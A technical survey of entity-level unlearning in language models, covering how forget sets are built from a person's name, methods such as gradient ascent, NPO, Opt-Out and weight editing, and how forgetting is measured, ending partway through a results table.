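# Entity-level unlearning: removing all knowledge of a person or other entity from a language model

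## Which facts have to go when a person is removed

Entity-level unlearning aims to remove all of a trained language model's knowledge of one person, character or organisation while keeping the rest. Researchers study it mainly because of privacy and copyright law. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have a company erase their personal data. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the article does not specify what a person must supply with the request. A company may therefore have little more than a name to work from.

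Search engines can handle requests to remove a person's information. The person submits the web addresses that should stop appearing under their name, and the company drops those entries from its index. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 of these requests a month. A language model has no such entries to remove. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers (the weights) with every passage of text, so whatever the model can later recall about a person is spread across those weights, with no link back to the source documents. Regulators also disagree about whether the weights contain personal data. The Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that the weights hold only statistical relations between pieces of words, whereas the European Data Protection Board holds that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous.

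Removing a person thoroughly would mean deleting every document about them and retraining the model. The energy for one training run can cost several million dollars, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) still gives the expense of retraining as the reason to look for another method. Finding all the documents is also difficult. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) selects training passages that contain the person's name, but acknowledges that this can miss passages that refer to the person in other ways.

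The person making the request cannot see which facts the model has learned. Staufer built a partial check. It takes facts about someone from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, turns each into a sentence, and compares the probability the model gives that sentence with the probabilities it gives to versions with false values. The fact counts as learned if the true version is the most probable. Across 200 people and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, memorisation rose with a person's web presence and with model size. But the check only works for facts that somebody has already listed (it covers 243 properties, from occupation to blood type), and the model may well have learned others.

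### The target set and the forget set

Most earlier work on unlearning was instance-level, meaning that it removed specific facts or texts that someone had listed in advance. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* that removing a whole person is a different task, and they defined it with two sets. The target set, S_T, is all the knowledge the model holds about the entity. The forget set, S_F, is the material the unlearning method works on, usually questions with answers. A method H updates the weights θ on the forget set, θ′ = H(θ, S_F), and an evaluation E scores the new weights on the target set, E(θ′, S_T).

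Under this strict standard, a method fails if it removes all twenty facts in its forget set but leaves a twenty-first in the model. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) sets a similar standard, using the actor Jackie Chan as its example. After unlearning, the model should reproduce no fact about Chan, however the question is worded, and should answer all unrelated questions as it did before.

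Nearly all the experiments below change the model by fine-tuning, which continues its training on a small set of chosen examples. The most basic unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs that training in reverse to make the original answers less likely. Researchers often measure the result with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer reproduces in order. The score should be low on questions about the removed person and high on all others.

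Nobody can write down the full target set for a real person. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors. Each has 20 question-answer pairs, which researchers teach to a model by fine-tuning. The model cannot have learned about these authors anywhere else, so the 20 pairs can serve as the full target set. For *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead chose 200 famous real people about whom existing models already have knowledge. They wrote 13,131 probes for knowledge that should be removed and 11,379 for knowledge that should stay. The probes come from Wikipedia passages, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 8B could answer, so they cover only a sample of a model's knowledge about a person. Ma and colleagues object that this brings RWKU closer to instance-level unlearning, and their objection seems fair.

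RWKU clearly marks where knowledge of a person ends. A model asked to forget the novelist Stephen King should lose the fact that he wrote "The Shining", but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Jin and colleagues count the second fact as neighbour knowledge, which is closely related to the target but doesn't belong wholly to it. They found such neighbours by following the links on each person's Wikipedia page, then filtering them by popularity and with GPT-4. Others could draw the boundary slightly differently, and a method's neighbour score depends on where it is drawn.

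### Building a forget set from a name

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to turn the person's name into a set of samples and unlearn those. If the requester had to supply the forget set instead, they would have to send private text to the company, which creates another chance for it to leak. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company would struggle to vet the text, since a malicious user could submit somebody else's data or text designed to damage the model.

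Ma and colleagues get the samples from the model itself. They first prompt it to write questions about the person, and keep only those that contain the name and do not repeat an earlier question. The model then answers each question by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at every step. They show the model each question with its answer and ask whether the statement is correct. They do this five times, shuffling the order of the "yes" and "no" options because models tend to favour an option for its position, and keep a pair only if the model answers yes every time. Passing this test shows that the model's answer is stable, but not that it is true. The test also doesn't cover questions that the model didn't generate.

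On TOFU, Ma and colleagues measure how much of the target set a constructed forget set covers. They match each pair in the forget set to the most similar pair in the target set using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning from a language model's internal representations of the words. Each target pair receives the highest score among the forget pairs matched to it, or zero if there are none. Knowledge coverage is the average of these scores over the whole target set.

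Suppose the target set holds four facts about an author: a birthplace, a birth year, the father's job and a prize. The constructed forget set has three questions. Two match the birthplace, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third matches the father's job, with a score of 0.7. The birthplace gets the higher of its two scores, and the birth year and the prize get 0. Coverage is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.40.

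Real coverage was no better than this. On Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned on TOFU, one round of probing produced 10 pairs per author, with a coverage of 0.21. Reaching 20 pairs took 6.45 rounds on average and raised coverage to 0.31. Reaching 40 pairs, twice the 20 in each author's target set, took 35.75 rounds and raised coverage to only 0.41. Going from 30 pairs to 40 took 18.4 rounds and added 0.05 to coverage.

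A forget set's coverage seems to matter more than its size. When Ma and colleagues enlarged the forget set, forgetting improved, but the model's general ability declined with most methods. When they instead kept the size at 20 and replaced half of the constructed pairs with real ones from the target set, coverage rose from 0.31 to 0.60. As the share of real pairs grew, forgetting improved for most methods and general ability stayed about the same.

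Jin and colleagues have the model write descriptions of the person and use that text as the forget set, without checking individual facts. They compared this with using text from the person's Wikipedia page. They applied gradient ascent to all the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one person at a time, and averaged the results over 100 people. Before unlearning, the model scored 79.6 on the forget probes and 90.7 on the neighbour probes (ROUGE-L recall, out of 100). The forget score fell to nearly the same level with both texts, 41.9 with the self-written text and 41.4 with the Wikipedia text. The neighbour score fell to 79.0 with the self-written text and to 68.1 with the Wikipedia text, which lowered it about twice as much.

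On the smaller Phi-3 Mini, the difference appeared in the forget score, which fell from 51.8 to 21.6 with text the model wrote itself but only to 42.2 with Wikipedia text. The neighbour scores were fairly close, at 50.2 and 54.6. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant material, whereas the model's own text is closer to what it has stored. Their comparison cannot settle whether this is the cause, but a later experiment comes closer to doing so.

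### Facts left out and facts never learned

In *Confess What You Know* (September 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues looked at what happens when a forget set does not match the model's knowledge. The set can omit facts that the model knows, which they call under unlearning, or include facts that the model never learned, which they call out-of-knowledge unlearning.

In one experiment, researchers taught Llama 2 7B Chat ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors and all 20 facts about each of the other 180. One forget set contained five of the ten facts the model had learned about each of the 20 authors. Another contained the same five plus five that the model had never seen. The researchers ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on each set and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

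| Facts tested | Before | After unlearning five known facts per author | After adding five unknown facts per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but omitted, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The likelihood of the omitted facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624. But the likelihood of facts about other authors also fell, to 0.658, so almost all of the first drop came from general damage to the model rather than from forgetting the person.

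One step of gradient ascent on a forget set F moves the weights by ηg_F, where g_F is the gradient of the loss on F and η is the step size. To a first approximation, this raises the loss on any other set of facts D by η⟨g_F, g_D⟩, where ⟨g_F, g_D⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. Forgetting therefore spreads to facts about the same person that were left out of F only to the extent that their gradient points in the same direction as g_F. Kim and colleagues computed this predicted rise for the omitted facts and subtracted the predicted rise for facts about other authors, to remove the general damage. The difference stayed near zero throughout. So gradient ascent on five facts about an author raises the loss on five more facts about that author by about the same amount as on facts about other authors. It is less clear whether this also holds for a celebrity. The model learned each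 invented author from a handful of question-answer pairs, whereas a celebrity appears in a great many documents that connect one fact with another.

Adding the unknown facts to the forget set barely helped with the requested facts (0.292 against 0.312), but it lowered the score on other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. Stronger forgetting from the larger forget set probably doesn't explain this drop. After 36 steps, the requested facts were about equally forgotten (0.442 without the unknown facts and 0.410 with them), while the scores on other authors were 0.749 and 0.485. A fact that the model never stored gives unlearning nothing specific to erase, and Kim and colleagues found that its gradient overlaps heavily with the gradient of the knowledge the model should keep. If Wikipedia pages contain many facts that a given model never learned, this would account for at least part of the extra damage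 in the RWKU comparison.

### Confession and memory graphs

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a more careful way of questioning the model. It gives the target model a name and asks it five times to recall everything it can about the entity. GPT-4o then breaks the answers into triples of subject, relation and object, and splits any triple that contains more than one fact. Where the object has attributes of its own, CONFS asks about those too. If the model has named a book by the author, for example, the follow-up might ask for its year of publication. An answer of "unknown" ends that line of questioning. GPT-4o turns the resulting facts into questions, and the target model answers each one five more times. A separate model checks those answers for contradictions with the original one, and CONFS discards the question and its original answer if the contradictions are too frequent. CONFS keeps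 false answers that the model gives consistently, because the model would keep giving them to users. The procedure takes about four minutes per TOFU author on one H200 GPU.

For the 20 authors, CONFS produced 300 pairs, which recovered 38 per cent of the 400 facts that the model had learned. About 43 per cent of the pairs matched a real fact. A set in the style of RWKU had 4,000 pairs and recovered 16 per cent of the facts. The consistency check cut the CONFS set from 757 pairs to 300 without losing any recovered facts. These figures somewhat understate how well CONFS did, because the scoring gives no credit when two short questions together cover one long answer. Still, most of the facts that the model had learned about these authors have no full match in the best forget set.

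The choice of set had a substantial effect on unlearning on TOFU. Under gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B Chat, the CONFS set lowered the probability of the target answers from 0.990 to 0.372 and left other authors at 0.621. The RWKU-style set reached a similar 0.385 but lowered other authors to 0.368. The sets differ greatly in size, which may explain some of this. The advantage mostly disappeared on real people. Over the first ten people in RWKU, with the same base model, gradient ascent gave a score on direct questions of 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's own method. The gap was larger when the researchers trained the model to refuse instead (0.368 against 0.525), though the neighbour score on direct questions then fell from 0.529 to 0.488.

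Li and colleagues had published another approach in April 2026. Their system, MAGE, maps what the model associates with a person. It asks the model ten times for short statements about, say, Taylor Swift, and extracts the names and other specific items from the replies. An item that turns up in at least a fifth of the replies becomes a node in a graph. MAGE then asks how each of these items relates to Swift, which yields further nodes, and it weights each link by how often the two items come up together. Random walks along the stronger links pick out pairs of items, and the model writes a statement connecting each pair. The statement becomes a question with the person as its answer, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. Walks that avoid the person supply questions about neighbours, for use as examples of what to keep. (*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*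 (2026) also probes the model and extracts up to 100 names and concepts that characterise the target, but uses them to build a synthetic text.)

Following associations reaches facts that direct questions miss. For one TOFU author, Ma and colleagues' probing recovered the birthplace and both parents' occupations, but also produced a false third occupation. MAGE found the birthplace, birth year, genre, a prize and several books, but missed the gender and the parents' occupations. A method that moves from name to name will tend to miss facts that contain no name. Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two of TOFU's 200 authors from Llama 2 7B Chat. The probability of the target answers fell from 0.995 to 0.149 with MAGE's set, 0.426 with Ma and colleagues' probing, and 0.035 with the original training pairs.

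In tests on real people, MAGE removed much of the knowledge about the target, but also much of the knowledge about its neighbours. Li and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat and averaged the results over eight people from RWKU. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a bounded form of gradient ascent whose effect weakens as an answer becomes unlikely. The forget score fell from 0.678 to 0.330, and the neighbour score fell from 0.690 to 0.404. That is a large loss for a method meant to spare the neighbours, although this run did not use MAGE's neighbour questions. A forget set built from Wikipedia with GPT-4o's help gave similar results under NPO (0.369 and 0.453), so MAGE's graph is not the only cause. Ma and colleagues' probing kept the neighbour score at 0.679, but it removed no knowledge of the target, since the forget score was 0.684, slightly higher than before unlearning.

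Li and colleagues also varied the share of true statements in MAGE's forget set from none to all, and the results under gradient ascent hardly changed. Unknown facts did damage in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they came from outside the model, whereas MAGE's false statements came from the model itself. If so, a useful forget set consists of what the model would say about the person, true or not. Llama 3 8B readily produced the full name "Taylor Alison Swift" and Llama 2 7B did not, so a forget set built from one of them may fit the other badly. Rebuilding the set is feasible but takes many queries, since MAGE needed about 88 rounds of questioning for each famous person, with up to ten queries in a round.

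## Ways to make the model forget

Once a company has a forget set, it must decide how far to intervene in the model. The mildest options leave the weights alone and change the model's input, its internal computations while it answers, or its output. Fine-tuning and editing change the weights.

### Leaving the weights alone

The method that takes the least compute is in-context unlearning, which places an instruction before the user's question. Jin and colleagues told the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this cut the overall forget score on RWKU from 79.6 to 12.8, lower than any of their methods that change the weights. But the neighbour score also fell, from 90.7 to 55.7, because the model stopped answering many questions it should have answered. On Phi-3 Mini, which follows instructions less well, the forget score only fell from 51.8 to 36.0.

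The wording of the instruction may matter too. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) used a narrower instruction, which told the model to say it did not know if the question was about the person and otherwise to answer as best it could. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the forgetting score, where higher is better, from 45.5 to 64.8 and left the score for retained knowledge almost unchanged (51.2 before, 51.3 after). Training methods that also protected other knowledge reached forgetting scores between 72 and 88.

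An instruction telling the model to withhold what it knows about an entity works only while the company controls the prompt. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the instruction out. The instruction also gets longer with each new removal request.

Steering changes the model's internal activations as it answers. Jin and colleagues prompted the model with keywords for an expert on the person and then for a novice, and recorded the activations each time. They used these to calculate a vector representing the absence of the knowledge, then shifted the activations with it during later answers. This worked poorly on Llama 3 8B. The forget score was 34.8 and the neighbour score 42.6, and the score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 53.5 to 17.9. The vector seems to have impaired the model's knowledge in general. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026)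 instead looks for a direction tied to the particular person, suppresses it, and then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the effect.

An output filter checks each answer and blocks those about the person. It cannot damage the model's other knowledge, and it is easy to remove if an unlearning request turns out to be fraudulent. But a filter that looks for Stephen King's name would let through an answer that describes him without naming him, and a stricter filter would block more harmless answers.

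*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) classifies blocking an output as behavioural suppression, because the knowledge may still be recoverable. This risk is the main argument for changing the model's weights.

### Training the model to forget

Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x. Ordinary training minimises −log p_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent minimises the opposite, averaged over the forget set F:

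L_GA = E_F[log p_θ(y|x)]

The gradient ascent loss, log p, has no lower limit because it goes to minus infinity as p, the probability of the answer, approaches zero. For an answer that is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of log p with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p, so it rises from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers the model has already lost, and those updates can damage anything else that depends on the same weights.

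Two common remedies add a retain set R. Gradient difference trains on it in the ordinary way, while the KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on it close to those of the original model, whose weights are θ₀:

L_GD = L_GA − λ E_R[log p_θ(y|x)]

L_KL = L_GA + λ E_R[KL(p_θ₀(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))]

The number λ sets the weight given to retention. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. Gradient difference trains the model to give the reference answers, even where the original model would have answered differently, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes from the original model's predictions.

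Neither remedy protects neighbours automatically. When Li and colleagues added gradient difference to gradient ascent with MAGE's forget set, the forget score improved from 0.537 to 0.486, but the neighbour score fell from 0.638 to 0.584. Choi and colleagues found that a retain set of general instructions preserved much less than one that also included questions about neighbours.

A different approach is to train the model towards a refusal:

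L_IDK = −E_F[log p_θ("I don't know"|x)]

Refusal training is ordinary training on new answers, so the loss cannot grow without limit, but the model also starts refusing questions about other people. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way and got a forget score of 33.1 and a neighbour score of 67.4. A low forget score is also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) found that a model that refuses nearly everything and one that answers without leaking get similar scores on RWKU. Training the model to prefer invented facts about the person is worse for its general knowledge. When Jin and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the TriviaQA score fell from 53.5 to 25.8.

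In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) try to stop refusals from spreading to questions about other people. They first train the model to refuse questions about the person it should forget. They then use GPT-4o-mini to rewrite those questions with another name, such as J.K. Rowling in place of Stephen King. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing the original questions and answering the rewritten ones.

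### Why NPO's push fades

Negative preference optimisation keeps the aim of gradient ascent but compares the model with its original version:

L_NPO = −E_F[log σ(−β log(p_θ(y|x) / p_θ₀(y|x)))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a positive number chosen in advance. Write r for the ratio p_θ(y|x) / p_θ₀(y|x), which is 1 at the start and falls as the model forgets. The loss for one example then simplifies to log(1 + r^β), which can never go below zero. Its gradient is

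β · r^β / (1 + r^β) · ∇ log p_θ(y|x)

The last factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent. NPO multiplies it by a weight that starts at β/2 and goes to zero as r does.

With β = 0.1, the value Choi and colleagues used, the weight starts at 0.05. Once an answer has become ten billion times less likely, r^β is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.009, or 18 per cent of its starting value. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a 20-token answer to become that unlikely, each token only has to become about a third as likely. A smaller β makes the weight shrink more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

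The fading delays collapse but does not prevent it. When Choi and colleagues applied NPO to Llama 3.1 8B without a retain set, the retained-knowledge score fell to zero, and the average over eight standard benchmarks fell from 64.7 to 37.5. Gradient ascent did slightly worse, at 33.8. With a retain set, NPO averaged 62.8 and gradient ascent 61.5, so the retain set made far more difference than the choice of loss. Jin and colleagues also ran NPO without a retain set, on Llama 3 8B, but kept a neighbour score of 72.6, presumably because their training did not go as far.

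LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, is gentler still, but it removed very little in Jin and colleagues' tests. NPO with LoRA left the forget score at 69.7.

### Opt-Out and the ELUDe dataset

Choi and colleagues designed Opt-Out to remove all knowledge of a person from a model, and built a dataset called ELUDe to test it. They chose 20 target people from the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia. For each target they chose ten neighbours, people whose pages link to and from the target's page, favouring those with the most page views. Some targets share neighbours, so there are 144 distinct neighbours in total. GPT-4o turned every paragraph of these pages into as many question-answer pairs as it could, producing 15,651 pairs to forget and 90,954 to retain. The pairs are accurate, but the researchers rated 86 per cent of a sample of the forget pairs as relevant. One irrelevant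 pair was about the occupation of Cristiano Ronaldo's mother.

Opt-Out adds a third term to NPO and ordinary training on the retain set:

L = L_NPO − E_R[log p_θ(y|x)] + λ · SW(θ, θ₀)

SW is the sliced Wasserstein distance between the new weights and the original ones. The Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory, measures the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth. Computing it exactly for billions of weights is infeasible, so the sliced version projects both sets of weights onto random directions and averages the distances along them, which are much simpler to compute. Choi and colleagues hope that this lets the weights that matter for forgetting move a long way while holding the others in place. It is not obvious that it does, because the distance compares the weights as a distribution, so two weights that swapped values would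 add nothing to it.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Opt-Out scored 87.8 for forgetting, compared with 82.6 for NPO with the same retain set, and both methods scored 46.6 for retained knowledge. On Phi-3.5 Mini, Opt-Out scored 76.5 for forgetting and NPO scored 67.5. The forgetting score combines the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L recall and the truth ratio, which compares the likelihood of false answers with that of a reworded true one. Most of the gain on Llama came from the truth ratio, which rose from 66.1 with NPO to 75.4 with Opt-Out, while recall fell from 8.5 to 6.3. So compared with NPO, Opt-Out made the model's replies leak slightly less, and had a larger effect in lowering the probability of true answers relative to false ones.

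It is doubtful how much of this is due to optimal transport, because a penalty on the largest change to any weight (the Chebyshev distance) scored nearly as well, with 86.3 for forgetting and 45.4 for retention. The results are also averages over only five of the 20 people, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may produce gibberish after unlearning.

### Editing the weights directly

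Model editing calculates a change to a few chosen matrices instead of finding that change through training. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (CAE), by Xiaoqi Han and colleagues, adapts model editing to remove everything a model knows about a person. CAE edits the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate with attention in each layer. Han and colleagues traced how the model recalls facts about 100 people from RWKU and found that disabling the MLPs disrupted recall much more than disabling attention.

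We can think of the output matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. A key vector k encodes the subject and the attribute in question, and Wk is the information retrieved. CAE changes W so that keys about the person retrieve nothing useful.

1. CAE takes facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into prompts with templates, and has a language model paraphrase them.
2. It runs each prompt through the model and records the key at the last token of the person's name. Many keys are nearly redundant, so CAE applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which the keys vary. It scores each key by its length along those directions and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for about 95 per cent of the total.
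3. For each remaining prompt j, it finds a vector δ_j which, when added to the model's hidden state h_j, makes the model answer that it does not know. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between h_j + δ_j and the average of the earlier edited states keeps the edits pointing the same way. Without it, an edit for one prompt can partly undo another.
4. It divides each δ_j evenly over several layers and solves for the change to W in each.

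The last step needs no training because it is a least-squares problem. Let K_F hold the keys to forget, K_R a sample of keys to preserve, and R the desired changes in output for K_F. CAE wants a change Δ for which ΔK_F is close to R and ΔK_R is close to zero. Minimising the sum of the two squared errors gives

Δ = R K_Fᵀ (K_R K_Rᵀ + K_F K_Fᵀ)⁻¹

Han and colleagues estimate K_R K_Rᵀ from 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia. For a single key k, the edit achieves a fraction s/(1 + s) of the desired change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k and C = K_R K_Rᵀ. This fraction is close to 1 when k is unlike the keys the model normally uses, and small when k resembles many of them. A neighbour whose keys resemble the person's gets little protection unless the sample happens to represent that neighbour well.

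CAE is appealing in practice because it needs fewer than 100 prompts per person and only one 40 GB graphics processor. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model needs two 80 GB processors.

### How the methods compare

The table gives overall RWKU scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with each person removed from a fresh copy of the model. CAE builds on MEMIT, an older editing method, by adding the selection of keys and the alignment of edits.

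| Method | Forget, 100 people (lower is better) | Neighbour, 100 people (higher is better) | Forget, ten people | Neighbour, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruction | 12.8 | 55.7 | 15.0 | 59.9 |
| Steering | 34.8 | 42.6 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 79.9 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | – | – |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 40.3 | 75.1 |
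| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 25.0 | 62.6 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 12.9 | 53.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty and adversarial training | – | – | 19.5 | 69.5 |
| KARU | – | – | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Across 100 people, CAE looks like the best compromise because it keeps as much neighbour knowledge as NPO and removes considerably more about the target. Its lead almost disappears on Llama 3.1 8B, where CAE scored 19.8 and 64.7, and NPO scored 22.5 and 66.0.

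CAE did worse in the ten-person test, where its neighbour score fell from 87.6 to 53.5, below even the plain instruction's. MEMIT's neighbour score was also much lower than before, but the instruction kept slightly more neighbour knowledge than it did over 100 people. The cause therefore seems to be a problem with editing in particular, rather than these ten people simply being harder to isolate. Han and colleagues do not explain the drop. In another ten-person run, they replaced the Wikidata facts with 70 prompts written by ChatGPT, and the forget and neighbour scores averaged about 14 and 70. If that result holds up, the choice of prompts matters as much as the editing method.

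In the same test, NPO combined with a KL penalty and adversarial training did well. Adversarial training alternates between finding disturbances to the model's activations that bring the knowledge back and updating the model to resist them. This combination removed somewhat less of the target knowledge than CAE but kept 16 points more neighbour knowledge.

The most recent method is KARU, which Wutong Xu, Yun Qu and colleagues describe in *What Should LLMs Forget: Reinforcement Unlearning of Knowledge Associations* (October 2026). It starts from RULE's refusal-trained model and changes the reward. RULE rewards or penalises a whole answer, although fewer than a tenth of the tokens in an answer about an RWKU person carry any facts about them. KARU penalises those tokens individually and rewards the tokens of a refusal. It also trains the model to spread its probability more evenly over possible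 answers, as a model does for facts it never learned, and trains it more often on the retain examples closest to the person.

The scores reported for the unmodified model in KARU's evaluation match those in Han and colleagues' ten-person test, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. KARU clearly improves on RULE, which scored 32.5 and 71.9, but does not clearly beat the adversarially trained NPO, which KARU's developers left out of their comparison.

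Small differences between scores in this table mean little. KARU's developers ran plain NPO on what appears to be the same test and got a forget score of 31.5, where Han and colleagues report 40.3. The set-up can matter even more. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which restricted changes to three layers of Llama 3.2, NPO and MEMIT removed almost nothing, while gradient ascent wrecked the model's ability to predict ordinary text. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also warns that ROUGE-L can rank methods differently from a language model acting as judge, because ROUGE-L penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

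### Removing many people

A company would have to handle many requests, either in batches or one after another on the same model. Jin and colleagues tried batches of 10 to 50 people on Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent began to collapse at 30 people. NPO and DPO could not remove the targets without damaging other knowledge. Refusal training was the most stable and did little harm to neighbours, which partly makes up for its weaknesses when removing one person.

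Adding a retain set does not stop unlearning from damaging the model's other knowledge. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs*, gradient difference removed 20 people at once from Llama 3.1 8B with a perfect forget score of 1.00, but the retain score was only 0.25. The paper's framework raised the retain score to 0.69. Averaged over the methods tested, the framework lowered the forget score slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81.

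Sequential removal is harder to judge because the tests are small. Han and colleagues used CAE to remove five people in turn from Llama 3 8B, and the earlier removals held. The first person's forget score was 0.11 after their own removal and 0.07 after the fifth. Han and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the same results show damage to people who had not yet been removed. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, perhaps because both are martial arts stars. Removing Chan then lowered the score for Warren, the next person on the list, from 0.76 to 0.26, so the model would have lost most of what it knew about Warren even without a request to remove them.

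*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU question-answer pairs about 20 invented authors in five rounds of 80, and the model stayed close to a retrained one on the forgotten pairs. Qiu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that unlearning methods were not ready for sequential requests, and none of these results overturns that finding. Even the largest batch in these experiments, 50 people, is about a thousandth of the number of removal requests that Google's search engine receives in a month.

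## Measuring whether the person is forgotten and what else was lost

Ideally, an unlearned model would behave exactly like one that had never learned about the person. To check this, researchers need the target set, so that they can test every fact, and a model trained on the same data without the person, for comparison. For a real person they have neither, because the target set is unknown and producing the second model would require the full retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

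### Truth ratio and forget quality

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided both problems by inventing the people. GPT-4 wrote biographies of fictional authors from attributes the researchers supplied, such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. In a trial without these attributes, most of the fictional authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". Because a model learns these authors by fine-tuning, it takes little compute to fine-tune a second copy on everyone except the authors to be removed. This copy, the retain model, shows how a model behaves when it has never seen them.

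The comparison rests on the truth ratio, which measures how probable wrong answers are relative to the right one. One TOFU question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 rewords that answer and also writes five false versions, one of which says romance. If ã is the reworded answer, â₁ to â₅ are the false ones and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer, the truth ratio is

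R = [(1/5) Σ p(âᵢ|q)^(1/|âᵢ|)] / p(ã|q)^(1/|ã|)

The exponents stop long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If the right answer has an adjusted probability of 0.8 and the false ones average 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about Montenegro might give all six answers about the same probability, for a ratio near 1. Maini and colleagues score a reworded answer because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable.

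Forget quality compares these ratios between the two models:

1. Calculate the truth ratio for every question about the removed authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model.
2. For each model, draw a curve showing the share of questions with a ratio below each possible value.
3. Find the widest vertical gap between the two curves. This is the statistic of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
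4. Convert the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

The p-value is called the forget quality, and a value below 0.05 means the models are clearly different. When Maini and colleagues tried to remove two authors from Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, none of their four methods reached 0.05. Some methods reached it when removing more authors, but only by making the model unusable.

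A high p-value is weak evidence that the two models are the same, especially with few questions. With 20 questions per model, the p-value drops below 0.05 only when the gap reaches 0.45, so the test can miss fairly large differences. A more thorough test, proposed for a 2023 unlearning competition, would need more than 500 copies of the model.

Forget quality also depends on how the answers are worded. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1 per cent of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B. Forget quality (log10) improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave some of the original answers word for word, including the jobs of one author's parents (florist and game developer). The final score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which still fails the test, but someone comparing methods could mistake the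 improvement for forgetting.

Cho and colleagues propose drawing 100 answers to each question from both the unlearned model and the retain model, then measuring how probable each model's answers are under the other. None of the five methods they tested came close to the retain model by this measure, and gradient ascent moved the model further away as training went on. For a question about the job of an author's father, retain models gave plausible answers such as "dermatologist", while the model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives". Whether a company should aim to match the retain model here is debatable, because a person who asks for removal may well prefer a refusal to an invented fact about their father.

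### Five methods with complete and constructed forget sets

Ma and colleagues used forget quality to measure how much an incomplete forget set matters. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Phi-1.5 on TOFU, then removed 20 authors one at a time with five methods. They ran each method on either the complete target set of 20 question-answer pairs or a set of 20 pairs they obtained by questioning the model. The second set had a knowledge coverage of only 0.31. The table gives the averages for Llama 2. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gives the reworded right answer a higher probability than any of five false ones, so guessing would score about 0.17.

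| Method | Forget quality, complete set | Forget quality, constructed set | Accuracy, complete set | Accuracy, constructed set | ROUGE-L, complete set | ROUGE-L, constructed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
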